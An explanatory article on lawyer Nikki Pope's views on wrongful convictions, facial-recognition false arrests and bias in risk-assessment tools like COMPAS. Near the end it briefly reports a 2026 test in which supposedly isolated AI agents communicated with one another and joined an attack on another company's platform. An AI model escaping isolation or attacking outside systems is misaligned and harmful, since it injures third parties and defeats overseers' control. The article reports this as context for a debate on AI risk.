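# Nikki Pope on algorithmic bias, facial recognition and AI in criminal justice

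## From wrongful convictions to algorithms

Nikki Pope is an American lawyer who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence at Nvidia, whose chips train and run much of the world's AI. She came to the subject through criminal justice. From about 2005 she volunteered on behalf of people imprisoned for crimes they did not commit, and she later studied the software that American courts use when setting bail and sentencing. Her main argument is that AI's most serious dangers are already here and affect particular people, such as a man arrested because a computer matched the wrong face.

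Police and courts use several kinds of AI. A facial recognition search compares one image, such as a still from a shop's camera, with a database of faces and returns the most similar ones. A risk-assessment tool estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. Both make mistakes, and can make more about some groups than others. Pope's published comments on these systems are few and mostly brief. She has said more about how courts convict innocent people, which is where her thinking about error began.

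### Career

Pope told The Daily Leader for *Author features the exonerated* (2016) that her background is not in criminal defense. She studied economics, took an MBA and held management jobs at companies including American Express and Comcast before going to law school at Santa Clara University in Silicon Valley, according to *Nikki D. Pope*, her Santa Clara Law faculty biography. After graduating in 2004, she worked in the antitrust division of the US Justice Department and then handled corporate transactions at the law firm Cooley.

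Her involvement with wrongful conviction started when she joined the advisory board of the Northern California Innocence Project, a group at Santa Clara's law school that works to free innocent prisoners. "I think it was 2005," she said in Tech'ed Up's *AI Mythbusting*, a podcast interview. With Courtney Lance, a friend from her school days in Chicago, she then set out to write a prison cookbook. The people they interviewed turned out to be more interesting than the recipes. The result was *Pruno, Ramen, and a Side of Hope* (2015), which tells the stories of ten exonerees and their families. (Pruno is alcohol that prisoners make themselves. An exoneree is someone whom the authorities have officially cleared after a conviction, usually because of new evidence of innocence.)

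Pope wrote in Santa Clara Magazine (2018) that exonerees do not qualify for the support services that parolees get, and that most receive no compensation. She and Lance promised half of the book's proceeds to the exonerees who told their stories. Pope also co-founded a nonprofit, The Pruno Fund. It gives newly released exonerees money for necessities and trains those who want to speak in public, according to Benevity's *The Pruno Fund*.

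Pope later became managing director of Santa Clara's High Tech Law Institute. Nvidia recruited her from there in 2020 as its first head of AI and legal ethics, according to a profile by her business school (Kellogg School of Management, 2024). An undated biography in NVIDIA's *What Is Trustworthy AI?* gives the same title. She still held a similar post in August 2024, when Black Hat's *Nikki Pope* (2024), a speaker's page for a security conference, listed her as in-house counsel and leader of Nvidia's Trustworthy AI initiative.

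### Why innocent people stay in prison

In an interview with Magdaleno in *Perspectives on Exoneration*, which Santa Clara's library published in December 2019, Pope described what goes wrong, starting with the burden of proof. At trial the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but after a conviction prisoners must show that they are innocent. They have to do it from a cell, usually with an unpaid lawyer if they can find one. They typically also have to ask a court for any evidence that might help them, because prosecutors, she said, tend not to release it. Clearing one person can cost millions of dollars.

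She also blamed police departments. Researchers have found ways to make eyewitness identification more reliable, such as having lineups run by an officer who does not know who the suspect is. Pope said New Jersey's attorney general had adopted best practices statewide, while some California police departments refused to, mostly because of the cost. She saw progress in the offices that some district attorneys, including those in Santa Clara County and Dallas, had set up to review doubtful convictions. But the quality of such an office depends on the district attorney in charge, and Dallas voters had since removed the one who created theirs.

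Her last complaint was that officials who break the rules escape the consequences. Her example was *Connick v. Thompson*, a 2011 Supreme Court case. New Orleans prosecutors had withheld evidence from John Thompson, who spent 18 years in prison, 14 of them on death row. A jury awarded him $14 million, but the Supreme Court overturned the award five to four. In Pope's view, the Court granted "what amounts to absolute immunity to prosecutors."

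That is too broad as a description of the ruling itself. Thompson had sued the district attorney's office for failing to train its lawyers in their duty to disclose evidence, and the majority held that a single violation of that duty was not enough to make the office liable. Individual prosecutors already had absolute immunity for the way they conduct a case, under *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976). Together, the two decisions leave someone in Thompson's position with almost nobody to sue, so Pope's phrase fairly describes their combined effect. She also said the Court acknowledged intentional misconduct "on a number of fronts." That is closer to Justice Ginsburg's dissent than to the majority opinion, in which Justice Thomas treated the case as one failure to disclose.

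### Maurice Caldwell's claim

Pope's other example was Maurice Caldwell, who wrote one of the stories in her book and spoke on a panel with her at Santa Clara in 2019. Ang described the event in *Stories of Surviving Wrongful Conviction*. The fullest history of Caldwell's case is a hearing officer's proposed decision in the California Victim Compensation Board's March *Meeting Agenda* (2024). The decision supports part of what Pope said and contradicts another part.

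In the early hours of June 30, 1990, four men drove to a San Francisco housing project to buy crack cocaine. A dispute broke out over the money, one person fired a pistol and another a shotgun, and one of the buyers died. The police had no leads until an anonymous caller told them to "check out" Caldwell, who was 23. The next day an inspector was interviewing Mary Cobbs, who had seen the shooting from her bedroom window, when a police sergeant knocked at her door and told the inspector he had Caldwell in custody, using Caldwell's name. Caldwell had filed a complaint against the sergeant six months earlier. Two weeks later Cobbs picked Caldwell's photograph out of six as the man with the shotgun, and she identified him again at a lineup and at the trial. In March 1991 a jury convicted him of murder, and the judge sentenced him to 27 years to life.

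The innocence project took up the case, and in December 2010 a judge threw out the convictions solely because Caldwell's trial lawyer had failed to investigate properly. Prosecutors refiled the charges and offered Caldwell a plea deal for time served, which he refused. Cobbs had died in 1998, and the judge would not admit her old testimony because it relied on an exhibit that had since gone missing. Prosecutors then gave up the case, and Caldwell left custody on March 28, 2011, after 7,494 days.

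Caldwell was freed without proving his innocence, so the burden of proof does not reverse quite as completely as Pope described. He had to prove his innocence only when he claimed compensation. At the time, freed prisoners in California first had to convince a state board that they were "more likely than not" innocent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *They were wrongfully convicted, freed from prison* (2019). Caldwell filed his claim in 2013. Six years later he was still waiting, Pope told Magdaleno, because law enforcement kept recommending a denial, even though a court had declared him "factually innocent."

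No court had found Caldwell factually innocent. A San Francisco judge refused to do so in 2016, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in 2018. The board denied his claim in October 2019, two months before Pope's interview appeared.

The evidence was mixed. Marritte Funches, who was serving a life sentence in Nevada for another murder, admitted firing the pistol and said that Caldwell had not fired the shotgun. Caldwell's lawyers doubted that Cobbs could have seen the gunman from her window, and they pointed out that after the trial she received $1,000, a better job and a trip to Disneyland. But Caldwell's own accounts had changed over the years. Cobbs had described a bare-chested gunman, and two of the people who supported Caldwell's alibi had at first told police that he ran outside that night without a shirt. Cobbs also said that Caldwell and his associates had threatened her. Michael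 Tubbs, one of the two board members who voted, said he did not feel even "a feather more" sure of Caldwell's innocence than of his guilt, and under the rule at the time, a tie went to the state.

Since a change in the law in January 2022, California has had to pay a person like Caldwell, whose conviction a court has vacated and whose charges prosecutors have dropped, unless the state's attorney general objects and proves guilt by clear and convincing evidence. A judge ordered the board to reconsider Caldwell's claim under the new law. The attorney general objected at first, but withdrew the objection in January 2024, after an appeals court ruled in another case that the board did not have to follow the findings of a court that had denied a request to be declared innocent. The hearing officer concluded that the board now had to approve $1,049,160, or $140 for each day in prison, and expressly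 made no finding on whether Caldwell was innocent. Caldwell had added more than 2,000 pages of exhibits by then, but the hearing officer did not need to weigh them because the attorney general, who now had the burden of proof, no longer objected.

Payment could be delayed even after a claim was approved. By January 2024, the California Victim Compensation Board had approved more than its $7 million budget for such payments that year could cover, according to draft minutes in its *Meeting Agenda* (2024) for May.

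Caldwell also sued San Francisco and its police for fabricating evidence against him. Mission Local (2021) reported that the city's supervisors gave final approval to an $8 million settlement in October 2021. The city did not concede that he was innocent or that the police had done wrong. It said it settled because a decades-old murder case would be hard to retry, according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco agrees to pay $8M after vacated murder conviction* (2021). His case is good evidence for Pope's point about the burden of proof, but weaker evidence for her claim that the state knowingly refused to pay a man whom its own courts had found innocent.

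### How often eyewitnesses are to blame

Pope called eyewitness misidentification "the number 1 cause of wrongful conviction." *A Numbers Game* (Vellucci, 2019) reports that Paige Kaneb, Caldwell's lawyer at the innocence project, told the compensation board much the same. Whether they are right depends on which exonerations one counts. The Innocence Project in New York has found mistaken identification in roughly seven in ten American DNA exonerations. In the National Registry of Exonerations, which lists all known exonerations in the United States since 1989, with or without DNA, the share is a little over a quarter. Perjury or false accusation appears in more than half of the Registry's cases, and so does official misconduct.

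The two lists differ because they cover different crimes. A DNA test can clear someone only if the real culprit left blood, semen or other biological traces, so most DNA exonerations involve rape or murder. Many of the rapes were attacks by strangers, in which the victim sincerely picked out the wrong man. The Registry also takes in drug cases, child abuse cases and a great many murders without useful DNA. In those the witness often knew the accused and lied, or the police hid or invented evidence, and nobody had to recognize a stranger's face. (One case can have several causes, which is why the shares add up to more than 100 percent.)

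Pope cited more than 2,500 exonerations since 1989, and DNA tests account for a minority of them. Her ranking is wrong for the full group, but mistaken identification is still common enough to justify the police reforms she wanted. Neither the full list nor the DNA list is a fair sample of all wrongful convictions, since both leave out undiscovered cases.

### From courts to software

A wrongful conviction is a false positive, or a wrong "yes." A facial recognition search produces one when it matches a photograph to the wrong person, and a risk-assessment tool produces one when it labels someone "high risk" who does not go on to reoffend. A false negative is a wrong "no," either a missed match or a "low risk" label on someone who does reoffend. For a given system, reducing one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other. If police require a closer resemblance before treating two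 faces as a match, they will arrest fewer innocent people and miss more guilty ones. Criminal trials involve the same trade-off, because requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt lets some guilty people go free so that fewer innocent people go to prison.

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer system treats different groups of people, or in the errors it makes about them. A system can be right nearly all the time and still be biased if its few mistakes fall mostly on one group. The cause is often the training data, the examples from which an AI system learns. As an example, Pope said on Tech'ed Up that she once asked an early image generator for an "American company CEO" and got four middle-aged white men. When she added the word "diverse," she got men with different hair colors. After more attempts she got one Asian man, but never a woman or a Black person. She said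 that newer generators do much better because their makers have either trained them on more representative data or corrected the output afterward.

Such a result can occur without anyone intending it. In the Kellogg profile, however, Pope put more emphasis on the people who build the systems. She said their biases "can be built into those algorithms," although many people assume that a machine cannot be biased.

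Pope told the host of Tech'ed Up that serving on the board of the innocence project led her to the use of technology in criminal justice. She left her law firm for the High Tech Law Institute and studied the programs that help courts, prosecutors and police decide how to treat people after an arrest. She found the work "very eye-opening" about the problems of AI, especially for women and minorities. According to her NVIDIA biography, *Nikki Pope*, her interests in technology and criminal justice reform "converged" in this research, and her volunteer work for The Pruno Fund informs the ethics side of her job.

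The research was still under way when a former partner at her old law firm, by then at Nvidia, called to offer her the new post of head of AI and legal ethics. She recalled that she did not know what that was, but she had been trying to get into the company for years. The innocence work still shows in her choice of examples. When asked about the "existential threat" from AI, which usually means the end of humanity, she talked about a Detroit man whom police had arrested in front of his wife and children after facial recognition misidentified him.

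## Facial recognition and mistaken identity

Pope told Tech'ed Up in 2024 that after the arrest, the Detroit man had "some stress issues" and a heart attack, and lost his job. She did not name him. The arrest in front of his family fits Robert Williams, one of the first Americans known to have gone to jail because of a false face match. The other details fit him less well, and Pope seems to have merged his story with another man's.

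### The Detroit cases

In 2018 a thief took five watches from a Shinola store in downtown Detroit. Facial recognition software matched grainy footage of the thief to an old driver's license photo of Williams, who lived in a suburb. A detective then showed six photos to a security guard, who picked Williams. The guard had not been in the store on the day of the theft, according to court filings described in Wired's *How Wrongful Arrests Based on AI Derailed 3 Men's Lives* (2022).

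The American Civil Liberties Union later sued Detroit on Williams's behalf, and its *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives his account of the arrest. In January 2020 officers handcuffed him in his driveway in front of his wife and two daughters, aged five and two. He spent about 30 hours in custody. When investigators showed him a still of the thief, he held it next to his face and said something like "That's not me at all." They realized he was right, but said they had no authority to release him. Prosecutors dismissed the charges on January 23.

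Williams did not lose his job. He developed post-traumatic stress disorder, according to the complaint, and he told Wired that he had suffered several strokes since the arrest. He wondered whether the stress of the case or the deaths of two siblings had caused them. Pope may have misremembered those strokes as a "heart attack".

The man who lost his job was Michael Oliver, whom police had arrested six months earlier at a traffic stop on his way to work. The same detective had investigated both men. Police accused Oliver of snatching a phone from a teacher who was filming a fight outside a school. The teacher first named a former student, but later picked Oliver from a photo lineup after facial recognition software had flagged him. Oliver has tattoos down both arms, but none were visible on the man in the video. In CBS News' *Wrongful arrest exposes racial bias in facial recognition technology*,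 Oliver said he missed work for court dates, lost his job painting car parts, and then lost his home and car.

A third Detroit case became public in 2023. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the carjacker had not been visibly pregnant, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Pope mixes up different people's cases, so her version is unreliable as an account of any one person. Her point still holds, because police did arrest one man in front of his children, and another man did lose his livelihood.

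### From a blurry still to an arrest

A search starts with a photo of an unknown person, called the probe image. Software finds the face and converts it into a list of numbers called a template. Older descriptions, including the one from CBS News, mention measurements such as the space between the eyes. In current systems, a neural network produces the numbers. Developers train it on many photos of the same people until it gives similar lists to photos of one person and dissimilar lists to photos of different people.

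The software then compares the probe's template with the template of every photo in a database, such as a state's mugshots or driver's licenses, and ranks the most similar faces. An examiner looks through these candidates and decides whether to send one to the detective as a lead. The detective is supposed to look for other evidence, but detectives have often gone straight to a photo lineup, then requested an arrest warrant if the witness picked the candidate.

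The output is a list of similar faces, and the right one may not be among them. If the culprit's photo is not in the database, everyone on the list is the wrong person.

Large databases make this worse. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. That would be an excellent rate for unlocking a phone, which takes one comparison. A search of a million photos takes a million comparisons, so on average it yields

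1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 false matches.

The chance of at least one false match is over 99.99 percent. If the error rate is ten times higher for some group, the same search yields about 100 false matches.

This is a simplification, because false matches mostly occur between people of the same sex and race and of similar age. The number of false matches therefore depends on who is in the database. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) points out that Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to be arrested for minor crimes, and that mugshot databases therefore contain a disproportionate number of them. A search for a Black suspect would turn up more innocent lookalikes even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

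James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said in 2020 that if his officers used facial recognition by itself to identify someone, "96% of the time it would misidentify." The figure was an estimate, and department policy prohibited using the technology that way. But a system that rarely errs on a single comparison could still produce mostly wrong names, because each search makes many comparisons.

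### How a lookalike misleads a witness

In a typical photo lineup, a witness sees the suspect and five "fillers," people the police know are innocent. If the suspect is innocent too, and looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, a witness who guesses will choose the suspect about one time in six. A face search removes that protection, because a computer has selected the suspect's face, out of perhaps millions, for its resemblance to the culprit, while the fillers only fit a general description. Phil Mayor, a lawyer for Williams, told Michigan Public that the police had in essence "used a computer to create a rigged lineup."

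Suppose, for illustration, that witnesses pick the suspect 60 percent of the time when the suspect is guilty and 10 percent of the time when the suspect is innocent. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If the innocent suspect looks so much like the culprit that witnesses pick him 50 percent of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The detective may believe that a witness has independently confirmed the computer's match, when both identifications rest on the same resemblance.

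Mistaken eyewitnesses helped convict innocent people long before police had facial recognition software. A wrong match from a face search makes this mistake easier, because it puts an innocent person who looks like the culprit in the lineup. Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, counted at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such a lineup.

In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, and accused him of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. Their evidence was a possible match from grainy footage and a restaurant employee who picked his photo from a lineup. They did not tell the court that an employee had called the suspect a "regular" there, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

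### The Detroit settlement

Williams's lawsuit ended in June 2024. Detroit paid him $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, and agreed to new rules without admitting liability. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the full text. Its rules apply at each step of the process:

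- **Search:** Police may search only with still images, and only when investigating a home invasion or a serious violent crime such as robbery or murder. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve any lead.
- **Disclosure:** The examiner must record flaws in the probe image, any edits to it and how many other photos of the same person the database holds. If the software matched one photo of someone but passed over several others, that is a reason for doubt. Prosecutors must receive these forms whenever they bring charges.
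- **Lineup:** Police need independent evidence against a suspect before holding a photo lineup, and they may not use the picture that the search returned. An officer who does not know who the suspect is must show the photos one at a time.
- **Arrest:** A face match plus a lineup identification is never enough for a warrant. Detectives need other reliable evidence and the approval of two commanders.

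The city also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed face searches between February 2017 and August 2023. It must notify prosecutors of any that had no independent support. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

Outside enforcement matters because Detroit had broken its promises before. In July 2019, Craig told the city's police commissioners that officers would never make an arrest on a face match alone. Police arrested Oliver less than a week later. That September, the commissioners limited the technology to violent crimes and home invasions, and four months later police arrested Williams for shoplifting. Craig said both searches predated the policy. Williams told Michigan Public that he was mostly happy with the settlement, although he had wanted the police to stop using facial recognition altogether.

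The rule about who runs the lineup is one that Pope had wanted in 2019, before Williams's arrest.

### Is the software still biased?

The best-known evidence of racial bias comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers in 2019. According to *When Artificial Intelligence Gets It Wrong* (Swarns, 2023), Black and Asian people were 10 to 100 times more likely than white people to be falsely matched, depending on the algorithm. Those ratios came from one-to-one comparisons. In database searches, NIST found the highest rates of false matches for Black women, but some algorithms performed about equally well on all the groups NIST compared.

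The technology has improved since. The top-ranked algorithms now show "very low differentials" between groups in NIST's latest tests, according to *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, a report on Dillon's case in the trade publication Biometric Update. The claim that facial recognition in general is up to 100 times worse on Black faces is therefore out of date. It may still be true of a particular product, and a police department may not be using one of the best.

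Many of the known arrests would have happened even with better software. An algorithm with similar error rates across groups could still produce the ten false matches in the example above for every group. Images from security cameras are often dark, blurred or taken from a bad angle, which raises error rates even for good algorithms. Much of the failure was also due to human error. The Washington Post examined eight wrongful arrests and, according to Lazzaro, found that police had not checked alibis in six, had failed to collect key evidence in five and had ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three. Some officers described an unconfirmed result as a "100% match."

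Seven of those eight people were Black. Biased software could explain this, but so could mugshot databases that overrepresent Black people, or careless policing in cities like Detroit, where nearly 80 percent of residents are Black. Eight cases are too few to separate these causes. Dillon is white, and so is Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Bias can affect who faces the greatest risk, but removing it would not stop detectives from treating a lead as proof.

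### New York, Fargo and the current count

In April 2025, in a case unrelated to the Detroit one, New York City police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, according to Yu and Wessler. A face template contains no information about height or weight, so better face matching would not have caught the difference, and a person needed to compare the two men.

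Three months later, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had used facial recognition to identify her as the person who took thousands of dollars from a bank with a fake military ID, according to charging documents cited in FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail and was then held in North Dakota until Christmas Eve, the radio station NewsTalk 98.7 reported. In total, she was held for more than five months. Her lawyer got her released with bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, which police could have looked for before seeking her arrest.

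Fargo's interim police chief told the television network A&E that the investigation "could have been more complete," and the department has since adopted a facial recognition policy. Lipps sued the city and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

Counts of such cases vary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. Yu and Wessler named fourteen people in April, and the ACLU put the number at fifteen in June.

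Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The ACLU knew of no cases in Kentucky, so his brings the number of known cases to at least sixteen. In November 2026 a federal judge let him sue the detective, ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

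None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches American police run or how many arrests follow. The counts also leave out the technology's benefits. Marsheda Holloway, a Detroit woman, told CBS News that it had helped solve her cousin's murder.

### Arrests are not convictions

Pope's earlier work was about convicted people, some of whom spent decades in prison. In the face-match cases, prosecutors dropped the charges against Robert Williams, Oliver, Woodruff, Dillon, Lipps and Osorio. Being wrongly charged is a serious harm, but these cases do not show that facial recognition has sent innocent people to prison after a trial.

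Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019, accusing him of stealing snacks from a hotel gift shop and nearly hitting an officer with a car. He spent ten days in jail. Because he had an earlier drug conviction, he feared a long sentence and considered pleading guilty to something he had not done. About six months later, he found a receipt on his phone for a money transfer he had made 30 miles away at roughly the time of the theft. He told Wired that without it, he could have been speaking to them from prison.

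Someone who pleads guilty is unlikely to appear on the ACLU's list. Most states do not require police or prosecutors to tell defendants about a face search, so a convicted person may never learn about it. The known cases disproportionately involve people who had a good alibi and found out what had happened, so the lack of known convictions is only weak evidence that there are none.

### The "real existential threat"

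Pope told Tech'ed Up that what counts as an existential threat depends on "where you are and who you are." In her Detroit story, she said, "the existence of that family was threatened by that technology." Her second example was a single mother applying for a mortgage, whom an AI may treat unfairly because its training data is biased against single mothers. In Techopedia's *The Big Interview With Nikki Pope*, she said that an AI that treats Black kidney patients worse than white ones could threaten their lives, and that people who deal with such systems "would call this the real existential threat."

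Pope presented the mortgage case as a hypothetical, and she did not name a kidney system. Medicine does have a real precedent, although it was a simple formula and not AI. Until 2021, American laboratories commonly adjusted estimates of kidney function by race, which made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were and could delay their place on a transplant list.

The arrests are the best documented. One recent case fits Pope's description better than the story she told. The sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, wrongly arrested a North Carolina man after a false match. He spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children, according to the ACLU.

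Pope concludes that regulators should deal with what is happening "today, right now," rather than what might happen to humanity in 10 or 50 years. This is persuasive as a claim about neglected victims, but it does not show that the larger danger is unreal. A false arrest in Detroit is no evidence about whether people could lose control of a much more capable AI, just as deaths from ordinary flu are no evidence against a future pandemic. Someone who worries about extinction can accept everything Pope says about these cases. They could add that nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone, whereas Detroit was able to pay Williams and change its rules.

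Pope would have a stronger argument if she said that lawmakers have limited time and should spend it on harms they can already see. But that argument depends on how likely AI is to threaten humanity, and her only argument on that question is that she does not understand how it could "if all you have to do is unplug the computer."

Events in 2026 complicate that remark. In August METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported that during a test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another and then joined an attack on another company's platform. In November OpenAI described a central system that can stop its models in under a minute. As Pope assumed, people can still switch these systems off, but someone has to notice the problem in time.

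## Risk scores and unrepresentative data

Before she joined Nvidia, Pope studied AI that rates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Robert Williams could show he was not the thief by holding the thief's picture next to his own face, but a defendant can't disprove a rating this way because the predicted crime has not happened. If a judge then keeps the defendant in jail, nobody will find out whether the prediction was wrong.

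### Pope's research at Santa Clara

Her findings are mostly unknown. She told Tech'ed Up that she was "writing my papers" when Nvidia called. Her Santa Clara Law biography mentions three law review articles but not their subjects. No published paper by her on bail or sentencing algorithms has come to light, and none appears in *Content Posted in 2021*, which lists what the school's online archive, Santa Clara Law Digital Commons, added the year after she left. She may have changed jobs before finishing one.

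The clearest evidence of her interest is "Predicting Justice," a one-day symposium that her institute co-sponsored in October 2019. In a Santa Clara University announcement, Pope called for a better understanding of how "biases within these risk assessment tools" harm vulnerable people. She assumed that the tools were biased, but she also called risk assessment "a part of our criminal justice system" and did not ask courts to stop using it.

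The High Tech Law Institute (2019) said in a newsletter that a law journal would publish a special issue on the subject, but no such issue has turned up either. The symposium's reading list, Santa Clara Law's *Predicting Justice* (2019), has 19 items, none by Pope. It includes the news investigation that made risk scores notorious and an academic study that defended one such score.

### How a risk score is built

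Developers start with the records of past defendants. They need facts that a court would have known at the time, such as age, criminal record and missed court dates, as well as what each person did after release. Defendants who stayed in jail had no chance to reoffend or miss court, so their records can't show whether they would have. The developers choose an outcome to predict, such as a new arrest within two years, and use statistics to find which facts best predict it. They give each fact a weight, which they often simplify into points, and add up a new defendant's points to get the score.

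Someone then has to decide what counts as a high score. From March 2011 to July 2013, Kentucky treated 0 to 5 points as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. One point could move a defendant from moderate to high risk, even though people with 13 and 14 points probably behave much alike.

Finally, a policy attaches a recommendation to each category, such as release without bail for anyone at low risk. The recommendation itself can affect the judge's decision. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared bail judges' decisions in cases with and without recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases.

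### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known risk-assessment tool is COMPAS, which Northpointe sold to courts and jails. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software rates their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth.

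For its main comparison, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used 7,214 people. It counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. These are the results for Black and white defendants, with the first two rows calculated from its published counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
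| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders labeled higher risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders labeled low risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people labeled higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled "higher risk." It also found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score after it adjusted for age, sex, prior crimes and later offenses. That result is harder to interpret because the questionnaire also covers other factors, so the remaining gap could reflect bias or facts that ProPublica had no data on.

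Northpointe based its defense on the last row of the table, which shows that a "higher risk" label was right about as often for Black defendants as for white ones. A judge could therefore read the label the same way for both. ProPublica replied that this was the point of view of the company's customers, mainly judges, and that things looked very different to the people the tool had wrongly classified as future criminals.

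Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp wrote the study on Pope's reading list that defended a risk score. It examined a tool that federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people after release. Among about 34,000 federal offenders, Black people had higher average scores, but Skeem and Lowenkamp concluded that bias was not the reason. ProPublica cited the study as earlier work in its own analysis of a different tool, COMPAS. In a rebuttal of ProPublica later in 2016, Lowenkamp, Anthony Flores and Kristin Bechtel found that COMPAS scores predicted new arrests about equally well for Black and white defendants.

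ProPublica had also made a mistake by dropping people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but keeping them if they had. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrected this, which lowered the measured overall rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The false positive and false negative rates barely changed, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

The correction also makes COMPAS's accuracy look worse. The tool classified about 65 percent of people correctly, but at the corrected reoffending rate, predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right 64 percent of the time. Unlike that prediction, COMPAS could distinguish between defendants to some extent. In ProPublica's analysis, people with high scores were 3.5 times as likely to reoffend as people with low scores.

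### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe and ProPublica were measuring different things, and a short calculation shows why the results had to conflict. It uses four quantities for each group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk.
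- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labeled high risk who do reoffend.

As a share of the whole group, the correct "high risk" labels are TPR × p and the wrong ones are FPR × (1 − p). By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong labels for each correct one. So

FPR × (1 − p) = TPR × p × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing both sides by (1 − p) gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

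Suppose a tool has a PPV and a TPR of 0.6 for two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group, the base rate is 50 percent. The tool correctly labels 300 of the 500 reoffenders high risk. Those 300 are 60 percent of everyone it labels high risk, so it also wrongly labels 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 40 percent. In the second group, the base rate is 30 percent. The tool correctly labels 180 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly labels 120 of the 700 people who do not reoffend, or about 17 percent. The tool is equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's standard, but non-reoffenders in the first group are more than twice as likely to be wrongly labeled high risk.

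The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in work on the COMPAS dispute. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores that express a probability. If a given score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in both groups, the groups cannot match on both the average score of reoffenders and the average score of non-reoffenders, unless their base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

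In Broward County, the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates. If COMPAS had been as good at identifying white reoffenders as Black ones, and its "higher risk" labels had been equally reliable for both groups, the identity gives a false positive rate of 27 percent for white defendants. The actual rate was 23 percent, compared with 45 percent for Black defendants. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), a newer analysis of the same data, also gives Northpointe some support. It found no racial disparity in reoffending among people in the same risk group over short periods. It suggests that differences in housing, jobs and social support may matter over longer periods, particularly for people with low scores.

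A court could equalize the false positive rates by requiring a higher score before it labels a Black defendant high risk. The tool would then miss more Black reoffenders, and the same label would mean different things for different races. *Reprogramming Fairness*, a law review article, favors taking race into account to balance the errors, and calls the most radical version of this approach "affirmative action." American courts are deeply suspicious of rules that treat people differently by race, so the approach would be hard to defend.

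The question of which kind of fairness matters more has no mathematical answer. Pope's work for exonerees suggests that she would worry most about false positives, but she is not known to have commented on the question.

### Pope's case for representative data

Pope has said more about how to fix biased AI in general. She told Tech'ed Up that developers must use training data that is "representative of the community that's going to be using the model," or correct the output afterward. She cited an early image generator that gave her four white men when she asked for an "American company CEO."

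One batch of four images with no women proves little. Pope said that 25 percent of American CEOs are women. If so, four CEOs picked at random would include no women almost a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). Her better evidence is that she never got an image of a woman, however she changed the request.

Her figure also shows that "representative" can mean different things. The figure is plausible if it includes the heads of small firms, but women run only about one in ten of the 500 largest American companies. A generator could match either number, and a user who asks for a "diverse" group wants something different from both. The developer has to choose among these goals, even with more data.

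Pope's other example is language. She said AI works well in only a few of the world's 7,000 or so languages. She imagined a pregnant woman describing a medical problem in Swahili to an AI that does not understand her. Translating with a dictionary would not be enough, because it would miss slang and local words that a doctor might need for the right diagnosis.

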